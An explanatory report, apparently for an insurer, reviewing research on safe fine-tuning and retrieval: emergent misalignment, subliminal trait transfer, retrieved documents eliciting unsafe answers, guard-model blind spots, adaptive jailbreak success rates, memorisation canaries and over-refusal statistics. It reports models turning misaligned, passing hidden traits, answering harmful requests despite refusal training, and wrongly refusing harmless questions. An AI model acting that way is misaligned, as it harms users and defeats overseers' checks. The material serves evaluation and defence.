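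Early stopping worked much less well when models were trained on reckless medical advice, the part of the study closest to insurance. All 12 open models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. Stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of the task performance. The test included questions about safety and harm, so some of the measured misalignment may have been medical recklessness carried over to a closely related subject. Even so, the result doesn't support the paper's broad conclusion that emergent misalignment is preventable.

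Early stopping preserved the models' performance on the task they were trained for, but that task was itself writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice. If an insurer trained a model on chats with undetected errors and stopped early, the model would be less likely to become malicious but would still give customers the wrong age limit. Early stopping takes little effort and is worth trying, but it can't replace correcting the answers in the chats.

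### Forecasting the damage before training

Knowing before training whether a dataset will cause harm would save money. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether AI models can predict this. The study combined 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour into more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy.

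They scored the forecasts mainly by AUROC, which measures how well a forecaster ranks harmful cases above harmless ones:

AUROC = the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful case gets the higher score

Suppose a forecaster gives two harmful datasets risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful dataset has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless dataset, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

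Seventeen frontier models, given 100 examples from each dataset and asked directly for a forecast, scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and some did no better than guessing. An insurer therefore shouldn't rely on a chatbot to judge whether its chats are safe to train on.

Chen and colleagues did better by breaking the question into four parts:

1. How often has this kind of misbehaviour appeared after fine-tuning in earlier experiments?
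2. How strongly and consistently do the examples push a model towards it?
3. What is the strongest push towards any of the 16 kinds of misbehaviour?
4. How often does the original model already choose the bad answer?

A language model searches the dataset and writes a report on its faults, and the scores for the second and third parts come from this report. A simple statistical formula then turns all four numbers into a probability. This method reached an AUROC of 0.80 on datasets and models not used to train the formula. On a test set in which half of the cases were harmful, it was right about 70% of the time.

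The method needs no access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model could use it. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers, it ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its stated probabilities were much less accurate. The formula is therefore more useful to a company that wants to act only when the risk passes a certain level.

The researchers also used the method to clean data. They used the forecast to choose which faults a classifier should look for, and the classifier removed the examples that showed them. They tried this on 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. On multiple-choice tests, the filtering produced the least added misalignment for three of four models and tied with an ordinary classifier for the fourth. However, the results were mixed compared with deleting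 the same number of examples at random.

The benefit was unclear in open conversations. An automated auditor talked to GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning and scored how concerning its behaviour was. The score rose by 0.09 with the new filtering and by 0.13 with no filtering, but the margins of error overlapped. The insurer's assistant will hold conversations, not take multiple-choice tests, so a low forecast is not enough reason to release a model. A high forecast is more useful because it gives staff a reason to reread the chats before paying for a training run.

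### Traits with no visible source

A careful enough expert could have recognised the wrong answers in the bad-advice experiments, but in subliminal learning a model picks up a trait from text that may contain no recognisable sign of it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment, published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any outputs that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

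The teacher's preference slightly changes how often it writes each number. To test how much information these frequencies carry, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The replacement preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in small OLMo models, so other patterns must also carry the trait.

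An identical model can learn the preference for owls from these numbers, even though a person can't see it in them. The same weights affect both the model's choice of numbers and its choice of animals, so training the student to write numbers more like the teacher's can also make its other answers more like the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that this happens under certain conditions when the two models start from the same weights.

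Subliminal learning is usually much weaker between different models. Tang and colleagues compared students with control students that had learned from the numbers of teachers without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the typical size of the increase when it did:

| Teacher and student | Training runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
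|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, at least in small models, but it makes a large difference. Many of the weaker results came from a search through different training settings, so an ordinary run between different models would often show no effect.

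Abilities can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model from about 27% to 60%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control.

### A preference hidden in paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model's preference can spread through ordinary sentences, since companies don't usually train assistants on random numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They discarded paraphrases that contained words associated with the animal or that a second model scored at 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from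 a model that had not been given a preference.

| Animal | Increase in preference |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points, possibly chance |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

Two of the five preferences passed strongly from teacher to student, and the other three had little or no effect. The two strong preferences passed even when the text contradicted them. When a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences calling them vicious bullies, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A model that rewrites toxic or manipulative chats could therefore produce text that is harmless and faithful to the original but still passes on the rewriter's traits.

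The study tested only one small model and trained it on the same data ten times, which gave it many chances to pick up weak patterns. No person checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, so some hints may have survived the automatic filters. The study also looked at a preference for dolphins, which is very different from a habit of misleading customers.

Testers can also easily look for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that liked emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of their 900 tests, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own trait did. A tester who asked only about emerald could conclude that little had changed.

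### Using a model to write training examples

These results matter to the insurer because, partly to preserve refusals, it may have a model draft training replies for editors to correct. Subliminal learning gives little reason to avoid such drafts if they come from the original model, without other fine-tuning or special instructions, because the student already has all of the teacher's traits.

The risk comes from anything that makes the drafting model different from the original. Suppose the insurer's sales team has a chatbot built on the same base model, with a hidden instruction to recommend Home Plus. If staff use it to draft replies about burst pipes, removing every mention of Home Plus from the drafts might not remove the preference. The experiments didn't test sales instructions, but the insurer can avoid this possible risk by using a clean copy of the model with only the style guide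 and the relevant policy section in its prompt.

Drafting with another developer's model should weaken subliminal learning, but the drafts will differ more from what the insurer's model would write, which may do more damage to that model's refusals. Preferences can also pass between model families through ordinary prose, according to two studies that Tang and colleagues cite. The other model's visible habits, such as flattery, will still pass on if editors leave them in.

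The text itself may show no sign of a problem, so the source record for each synthetic example should include the name and version of the model that wrote it, the full instructions it was given and any earlier fine-tuning. The insurer should also ask which of its 20,000 past chats came from a chatbot, or from agents who pasted in a chatbot's suggestions.

Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the drafting model directly for unwanted traits. This is easier than searching its output for them, because a tester can ask the model which product it recommends. Staff should ask the tuned model the same questions, and ask about related products too, in case the preference has shifted.

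A company that runs its own training can also limit how far the model moves from the original. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the usual training error:

total loss = error on the training examples + λ × difference from the original model's predictions

The weight λ stays at full value for the first of three passes through the data, then falls gradually to zero. This limits how much the model can change at the start, when the researchers found the penalty most useful, but still lets it learn the task later.

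They tested this on five models with up to eight billion weights, using maths solutions written by teacher models that had a preference for particular animals. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points, and the penalty reduced that increase to 0.9. Accuracy on maths problems improved by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it. Rewording the prompts in the training data was much less reliable. The penalty's effect on accuracy varied between models, and Llama-3-8B's improvement in maths was about seven points smaller with it, so the insurer would need to check that its assistant still answers questions about cover correctly.

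## Unsafe answers from safe documents

Researchers have found models that refuse a harmful question by itself but answer it when the prompt also contains ordinary encyclopedia text. This can happen without any fine-tuning or planted documents. Retrieval leaves a model's refusal training intact, but the model may still give unsafe answers from harmless documents.

### The Wikipedia test

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested the assumption on eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their 5,592 harmful questions came from publicly available safety tests and covered 16 kinds of risk, such as malware and disinformation. For each question, search software picked the five best-matching paragraphs from about 20 million in the English Wikipedia. Each model answered once without documents and once with the five paragraphs and an instruction to use nothing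 else. The guard model Llama Guard 2 labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

The researchers also had Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B check the paragraphs, and counted one as unsafe only if both models flagged it. By that standard, 94.7% of the questions brought up only safe paragraphs. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from six of the models:

| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
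|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, although that column covers a different, smaller set of questions, mostly about malware. But unsafe documents were too rare to explain most of the unsafe answers. When given documents, Llama-3-8B answered 9.2% of all the questions unsafely, and 82% of those unsafe answers came from prompts with only safe paragraphs. A perfect document filter would probably have lowered the rate only to about 8%.

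Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, so the effect isn't inevitable. Gemma-7B seemed to become safer only because it was bad at using documents. It declined to answer 22% of harmless questions even when the retrieved paragraphs contained the answer.

### Why harmless text might matter

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found two patterns. In some, the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as drawing on a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise someone on evading pursuit. In others, it added harmful details from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

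They tentatively suggest that developers teach models to refuse unsafe questions using examples that contain no documents. A request to summarise sources looks different from those examples, so the model may not refuse. Once it starts to answer, it draws on what it learned in pretraining as well as on the documents.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that instructions to search and summarise may shift a model's attention from safety to finishing the task. They gave five models tools for searching Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without retrieval and 85% with Wikipedia. Telling the models to consider ethical and legal problems before searching raised the other four models' refusal rates on that set but lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 76%.

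In a further test on a small Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline in safety. Adding more documents or improving the search made little difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content. However, the test varied only the number of documents and the accuracy of the search. It didn't include documents on unrelated subjects, so it can't show whether any text would have the same effect.

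### A controlled follow-up

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, published in September 2026, filled that gap. They removed the search step and chose the documents themselves, so that a poor search couldn't make a model look safe. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, and used 346 of them to test five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

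- with no documents
- with one document that contained all or part of the answer
- with documents on the same subject that didn't contain the answer (usually three)
- with random documents on harmless subjects (usually three)

Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with the expected harmful answer. The table shows how often the models gave the correct one:

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents | Random documents |
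|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

These figures measure only accuracy, and a wrong answer can still be dangerous, while a correct one may be a harmless piece of history. The researchers therefore measured harm separately, counting a response as harmful if at least two of three guard models flagged it. All five models gave harmful responses most often when a document contained the answer and least often with random documents. With related documents, the rate of harmful responses was close to or below the no-document rate for Llama, Gemma and Ministral, slightly above it for Phi, and well above it for Qwen.

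Qwen's correct answers rose by only 1.4 points with related documents, so much of the added harm probably came from answers that didn't match the expected ones. In one case, Qwen refused to explain how to spread a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With related documents, it wrote that the documents lacked the information, then listed steps anyway. With random documents, it wrote only that the information was missing.

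With random documents, many of the models' refusals cited a lack of information instead of the danger. Refusing for that reason isn't the same as refusing to do harm. If the insurer's chatbot won't tell a customer how to avoid a home inspection because it can't find anything on the subject, it may answer once someone adds the right file. Testers should therefore count refusals and record the reason for each.

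### What the guard models missed

The three guard models often disagreed. Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while ShieldGemma's agreement with each of them was below 0.5. The disagreement was especially large on subjects that matter to an insurer. The table shows the share of responses that each one flagged, averaged over all models and conditions:

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
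|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Explosives | 25.0% | 33.8% | 24.0% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and none of these clearly covers a fake invoice. An insurer that used it alone could conclude that its chatbot almost never helps with fraud.

Even a majority vote of the guard models missed some harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser read accurate answers that had not been flagged and thought many should have been. Some described non-violent crimes, and others gave detailed techniques after a note that they were for educational purposes only. The same weakness affects An and colleagues' results, which rely on one guard model. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than any single percentage, because the overall pattern was similar whichever guard model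 was used.

### Reconciling the results

All of this evidence fits the view that a document does the most damage when it contains the harmful answer. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models regained dangerous biology knowledge in the same way, from an abstract in the prompt. The studies disagree more about harmless documents, which made Llama-3-8B much less safe in the first study but had no such effect on Llama-3.1-8B in the second.

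One possible reason is that the studies define "safe" documents differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded related documents that contained any part of the answer. An and colleagues kept a paragraph in the safe group unless two models both classified it as unsafe, so that group may have included some partial answers. The studies also used different questions and different versions of Llama, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

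The choice of model matters. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found that adding Wikipedia paragraphs raised Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 16.2% to 44.3%. For a model of similar size based on Mistral NeMo, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 9.9%. The same Qwen model also responded badly to related documents in RAG-Safety-Bench, so it seems to have a particular weakness.

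Length alone doesn't explain the results. Random documents made the prompts longer but produced the safest answers. The comparison is imperfect because the random documents could be much shorter than the related ones. In an example that Indira Saravanan and Fraser describe in detail, the random documents total about 8,000 characters and the related ones 34,000. But the document with the answer is only 9,000 characters long, and documents of that kind reduced safety by far the most.

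Much longer prompts may affect refusals differently. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks that required software tools and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper's summary gives Grok's new rate as about 10%, but its results section reports that the rate halved. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. An assistant that receives five short chunks has far shorter prompts than these, but one that reads whole claims files may approach these lengths.

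### Missing tests of commercial models

RAG-Safety-Bench excludes commercial models because sending them its questions would break the providers' terms of service. The best evidence on commercial models is therefore the older results for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hadeliya and colleagues tested GPT-5, but on tool-use tasks rather than questions about documents.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (October 2026) tests newer models, but on unanswerable questions rather than harmful ones. When the search tool returned a refusal with a reason instead of results, Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 84% fewer made-up answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. For these two, the paper recommends putting the instruction not to answer in the system prompt (the hidden instructions) rather than in the tool's reply.

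Recent models therefore still fill gaps in the documents from their own knowledge, the behaviour that An and colleagues noticed. None of these studies shows how often a current commercial model does this when asked a harmful question, so an insurer that rents one has to measure it, with the provider's permission.

### The fraud manual

Suppose the insurer has an accurate manual for its fraud investigators, which states that claims below £800 skip the home inspection and lists the details that reveal a fake repair invoice. An investigator asks, "Which claims did nobody inspect?" and the assistant answers, "Those below £800." The investigator needs this information to decide which old claims to check.

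A customer then asks the public chatbot, "How do I make sure nobody inspects my home?" If the manual is in the index, the chatbot may reply, "Keep your claim below £800." The reply is polite, correct and based on a company document. It would meet nearly every rule in the style guide and pass a toxicity classifier. The reply is harmful because of who receives the fact and what they want it for.

The manual should be labelled Restricted, so a working permission check would keep it out of the public chatbot. But permissions don't settle every case:

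| Document | Assistant | Include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud manual | Investigators' search tool | Yes | They need it to check claims |
| Fraud manual | Public chatbot | No | It shows how to avoid an inspection |
| Fraud manual | Tool that drafts investigators' letters to customers | No | A letter could reveal what gave a fake invoice away |
| Published report on common frauds | Public chatbot | Only the advice on avoiding and reporting fraud | Customers don't need the methods |

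The investigators may read the manual in both of their tools, but only one needs it. Although the published report is "clean" in all three senses (inoffensive, correct and open to everyone), it doesn't fully suit the chatbot. Leaving out the methods won't keep them secret, but it stops the chatbot from finding the relevant passage and adapting it to a customer's claim.

A document therefore belongs in an assistant's index only if users need it for the assistant's purpose and the insurer could accept the most harmful answer a user might plausibly get from it. Whoever applies this rule should assume the model will give that answer. When a document contained the answer to a harmful question, even the two most cautious models in RAG-Safety-Bench supplied it about 41% of the time.

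Both main studies acknowledge that harm depends on the setting. An and colleagues note that answering legal questions from a collection of statutes might be acceptable, even though their test counts unauthorised legal advice as unsafe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser say researchers need to assess answers separately for an intelligence officer, a member of the public and a schoolchild. The insurer should likewise review its documents once for each assistant, starting with subjects such as fraud, security and medication.

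### What document curation can prevent

Removing the manual works well for facts that exist only in the insurer's files, such as the £800 limit. It works less well for general methods of fraud, because the model's training data probably includes many descriptions of fake invoices, and a harmless passage about how to submit a repair bill could lead the model to draw on them.

Filtering documents did little to reduce harmful answers in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. They started with a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to search and answer questions accurately, which gave harmful answers to 32.4% of the requests in one test. Removing unsafe documents from the search results lowered this only to 31.7%, and blocking unsafe searches lowered it to 30.5%. Training the model to be safe while using search lowered it to 2.2% without reducing its accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Filtering may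 have helped so little partly because harmless documents could also lead this model to give harmful answers, and because Wikipedia may have contained few unsafe documents to remove.

The training result suggests that if the insurer fine-tunes a model, some of its refusal examples should include retrieved passages in the prompt. One example could pair the section on repair bills with a request for a fake invoice. Zhan and colleagues used a more complicated method than training on examples, so the insurer would have to test whether this simpler version works.

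Document screening is more useful against the opposite error, refusing harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, mixed harmful and harmless passages in prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and it refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew. An older Qwen model refused only 4.7%. Keeping descriptions of crimes out of the customer index could therefore help customers get answers to ordinary questions. The investigators need those descriptions, so the insurer should choose a model for them that still answers legitimate questions about fraud.

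### Checking the answer

The two patterns An and colleagues found need different checks. When a model adds harmful details from its own knowledge, software can compare the draft answer with the retrieved passages and block anything they don't support. That check wouldn't catch "Keep your claim below £800" if the manual were in the index, because the manual supports it. A separate check for harm is needed to assess whether the answer is suitable for the assistant's users. The public chatbot's written policy could prohibit advice on avoiding inspections or deceiving the insurer, while the investigators' tool needs a different policy.

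The harm check should see the question and the draft answer but not the retrieved documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models used as guards on the same answers with and without Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average. The researchers read 150 of the changed verdicts on answers to harmful questions, and 64% had gone from right to wrong. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced these changes but didn't eliminate them. The check for unsupported statements needs the passages, so the insurer should run it separately.

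## Testing the curated system and adding other safeguards

None of the experiments described so far used the insurer's own data, so the insurer can't assume that curation has made its assistant safer. It needs a test that could show otherwise, and staff should write that test before editing begins, because anyone who chooses the questions afterwards can easily pick ones that the assistant passes.

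### The order of the tests

1. Write the questions and decide what counts as a pass. Lock half of the questions away.
2. Put the other half to the original model, with the prompt, documents and permissions that the finished assistant will have.
3. Train three versions: one on all the chats, one on the curated chats, and one on a set from which software has removed the same number of chats at random.
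4. Repeat each kind of training with five random seeds, because two runs on the same data can differ by several points.
5. Fix what the tests find, then use the locked questions once to decide whether to release the assistant.

Editors should first remove names and claim numbers from all three sets. Otherwise the insurer would be training a model on private data just for a comparison.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
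|---|---|
| Original model and all chats | Fine-tuning caused the change |
| All chats and random removal | Having fewer examples changed the result |
| Random removal and curated chats | The choice of chats mattered, as well as their number |
| Same chats, different seeds | How large a difference luck can produce |

If editors also rewrote replies, the insurer needs another version of the model, trained on the curated chats with their original replies. For retrieval, staff can run the same comparisons with different versions of the document index, without training a new model.

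Suppose the models trained after random removal answer 24%, 25%, 26%, 27% and 29% of harmful requests, and the curated ones answer 21%, 22%, 23%, 24% and 25%. The averages are 26.2% and 23%, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement, from a standard t-test, is about 0.6 to 5.8 points. With only one run of each, the insurer might have seen 24% after random removal and 25% after curation, and concluded that curation made the model worse.

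Fraser and colleagues found that results from repeated tests of the same model generally varied more after fine-tuning. They also raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects word choice, from 0 to 0.7. This made their Llama models comply with more unsafe requests on average but had no clear effect on Mistral. Staff should test at the temperature used for customers and ask each question several times.

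### What to measure

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Toxic replies | Ordinary questions and deliberately provocative ones, scored separately |
| Harmful compliance | Requests for fake invoices, scam emails and similar help, with and without retrieved passages |
| Wrongful refusals | Harmless questions that contain alarming words |
| Task accuracy | Questions about cover, checked against the policy wording |
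| Style compliance | Passes and fails for each rule in the style guide |
| Leaks by role | The same questions asked from a customer's, a finance clerk's and a claims officer's login |

Staff should always report harmful compliance and wrongful refusals together, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful compliance alone. Pairs of similarly worded questions work well for testing both. For example, the model should answer "How can I prove that the fire wasn't my fault?" but not "How can I make it look as if the fire wasn't my fault?"

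Filters need the same test. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a filter not trained for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions containing sensitive terms, such as questions about what the criminal law forbids. A filter with this problem could block questions from an insurer's customers, who ask about arson, theft and death every day.

### Planting marker strings

To test whether a tuned model has memorised private details, testers can plant false ones, called "canaries", in the training data and try to extract them. The insurer could invent 20 customers, give each a random four-digit code and write the codes into otherwise ordinary chats. It should also invent some codes and leave them out of the training data, to see how the model treats them in comparison.

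The simplest test gives the model the text before a code and checks whether it writes the code. A more sensitive test ranks the code against all the others by the probability the model gives it, then calculates an "exposure" score:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank)

With 10,000 possible codes, the top-ranked code scores 13.3 and the code ranked 5,000th scores 1. A code that the model hasn't memorised scores about 1.44 on average, according to *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026). For scale, *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) used 20 markers, each repeated ten times among 3,000 real records.

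Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times. The table shows how many repetitions it took for a model to reveal at least half of them. "Clipping only" is differential privacy without the random noise.

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Differential privacy (ε = 5) |
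|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never |

The models differ so much that a company can't assume a number of repetitions found safe in someone else's test is safe for its own model. The researchers recovered nothing from models trained with differential privacy, even though a guarantee of ε = 5 allows an outcome to become up to 148 times as likely. The loss of accuracy from differential privacy varied between models.

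Memorisation depends on more than repetition. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite emails that ended in a code. When the draft in the prompt included the code, the model learned to copy it and often couldn't recall it later, even after many repetitions. Recall could become reliable if the prompt hid the code and the model had to produce it anyway. Codes placed late in training were also easier to detect. Codes that appeared only twice seemed memorised when the training set included other codes repeated up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared twice.

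The insurer's markers should therefore appear in the same places as real details, and about as often. If agents' replies contain claim numbers that customers never typed, some markers should also appear only in agents' replies. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing the model with the marker's code visible in the prompt, hidden, and replaced by a different code. If the model outputs the replacement, it is copying it from the prompt rather than reproducing memorized training data.

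Markers like the invented "Project Bunny" in the test of Copilot are also useful in the document store. If each Restricted folder has its own invented name, any answer that mentions the name shows which folder leaked.

### How much 300 clean answers prove

Suppose testers ask 300 questions from a customer's login and get no confidential information. If the true leak rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

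p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A leak rate of 1% would mean 100 leaks in 10,000 similar questions. Dividing 3 by the number of clean answers gives approximately the upper limit on the leak rate, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers. A single leak in 300 answers raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

This limit assumes that the questions are independent. If the 300 questions are really 30 questions with ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the limit is about 10%. Splitting 300 questions evenly among four roles leaves 75 for each, with a limit of about 4% per role.

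Even 1% is optimistic if someone is trying to make the system fail, because an attacker doesn't pick questions at random. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 300 harmful goals. One fixed prompt per goal succeeded on 34.0% of them, while an attacking model with ten attempts at each succeeded on 74.3%. Most of the rise came from trying again. In a smaller test, an attacker that never saw Qwen's replies succeeded on 70 of 100 goals, compared with 72 for one that did.

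Short tests can mislead in the same way. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), one defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277. The insurer should give its testers at least ten attempts at each secret and record both the number of secrets they obtain and the share of prompts that work. This takes little computing time for a small model. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per goal on one consumer graphics processor.

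### Tracing a failure

When the assistant gives a bad answer, staff need the exact prompt it received so they can search it for the leaked or harmful content. If the content isn't there, they ask again without documents, and then ask the original model. They should repeat each question about 20 times, because if a fault appears in one answer in ten, a single retry would miss it 90% of the time, but 20 retries would miss it only 12% of the time.

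| What staff find | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The content was in the prompt, and this user shouldn't see it | Permissions or labels | Correct the access list or label, then check other chunks from the same source |
| The content was in the prompt, and this user may see it | The document | Correct it or take it out of this assistant's index |
| Only the tuned model gives the answer without documents | Training data | Correct or remove the chats, then retrain from the original model |
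| The original model gives the answer too | The model itself | Change the instructions, filter answers or choose another model |
| The answer appears only with documents, but they don't contain it | The effect of retrieved text on the model | Filter answers and add refusal examples that include passages |

Suppose a finance clerk learns from the assistant that Mr Osei can't climb stairs. The log shows that the prompt included the approval for his hotel room, labelled Internal. Someone has to correct that label and look for similar approvals in other claims. Retraining the model would not help, and a new instruction to "protect health information" would leave the passage in the prompt.

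Some failures have more than one cause, so staff should ask the question again after each fix. They should then add it to the permanent test set.

### Adding safety examples

A company that fine-tunes can mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Small numbers of them can help a lot, but only if the examples are good. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, such as maths and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They took these from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows average attack success rates:

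| Safety examples | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's rate, which the researchers attributed to poor-quality examples. DataRx selects only from examples that contain a refusal, giving priority to those where the model's own answer is furthest from refusing. Requiring real refusals seems to explain much of the gain. A simpler method that also kept only refusals, spread evenly over kinds of harm, cut Llama's rate from 59.2% to 27.9%, although adding no safety examples would still have been better. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two points.

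A company without access to the weights can use a cruder version. Staff send harmful requests to the original model and write refusals for the ones it answers. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues found that these examples protected all three models better than examples built from requests the models already refused.

Too many safety examples make a model refuse harmless questions. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Portuguese-language model, reports that wrongful refusals nearly doubled when the developers added refusal examples without adding general ones. The best balance was about 40% general data, which gave a safety score of 93.8% with 8.8% wrongful refusals. Training on harmless questions that look suspicious also reduces wrongful refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding one such question for every harmful prompt cut an eight-billion-parameter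 model's refusals of plain harmless prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%, but raised the success rate of attacks from 2–3% to 5–8%.

The wording of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models wrongly refused fewer requests when trained only on the reasons for declining than when trained on refusal statements. This fits the insurer's style guide, which already calls for refusals to include a reason.

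The DataRx experiments used about 70 to 100 safety examples each. If the insurer trains on 1,000 edited chats, 1% would be ten safety examples, which is probably too few to cover fraud, scams and privacy. It could start with 100 refusals and 100 harmless requests that resemble the refused ones, then adjust the numbers after testing.

### Adding an answer filter

An answer filter checks each reply before the user sees it, so it also covers faults that came from retrieved text or from pretraining. Bayoumi and colleagues combined one with two changes to the prompt. Their software marks the user's message as data, a technique called spotlighting, and adds a reminder to be safe. After the model answers, the same model rereads only its answer and gives a one-word verdict. The paired figures are for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

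| Defence | Goals reached, one fixed prompt | Goals reached, ten attempts | Harmless questions refused |
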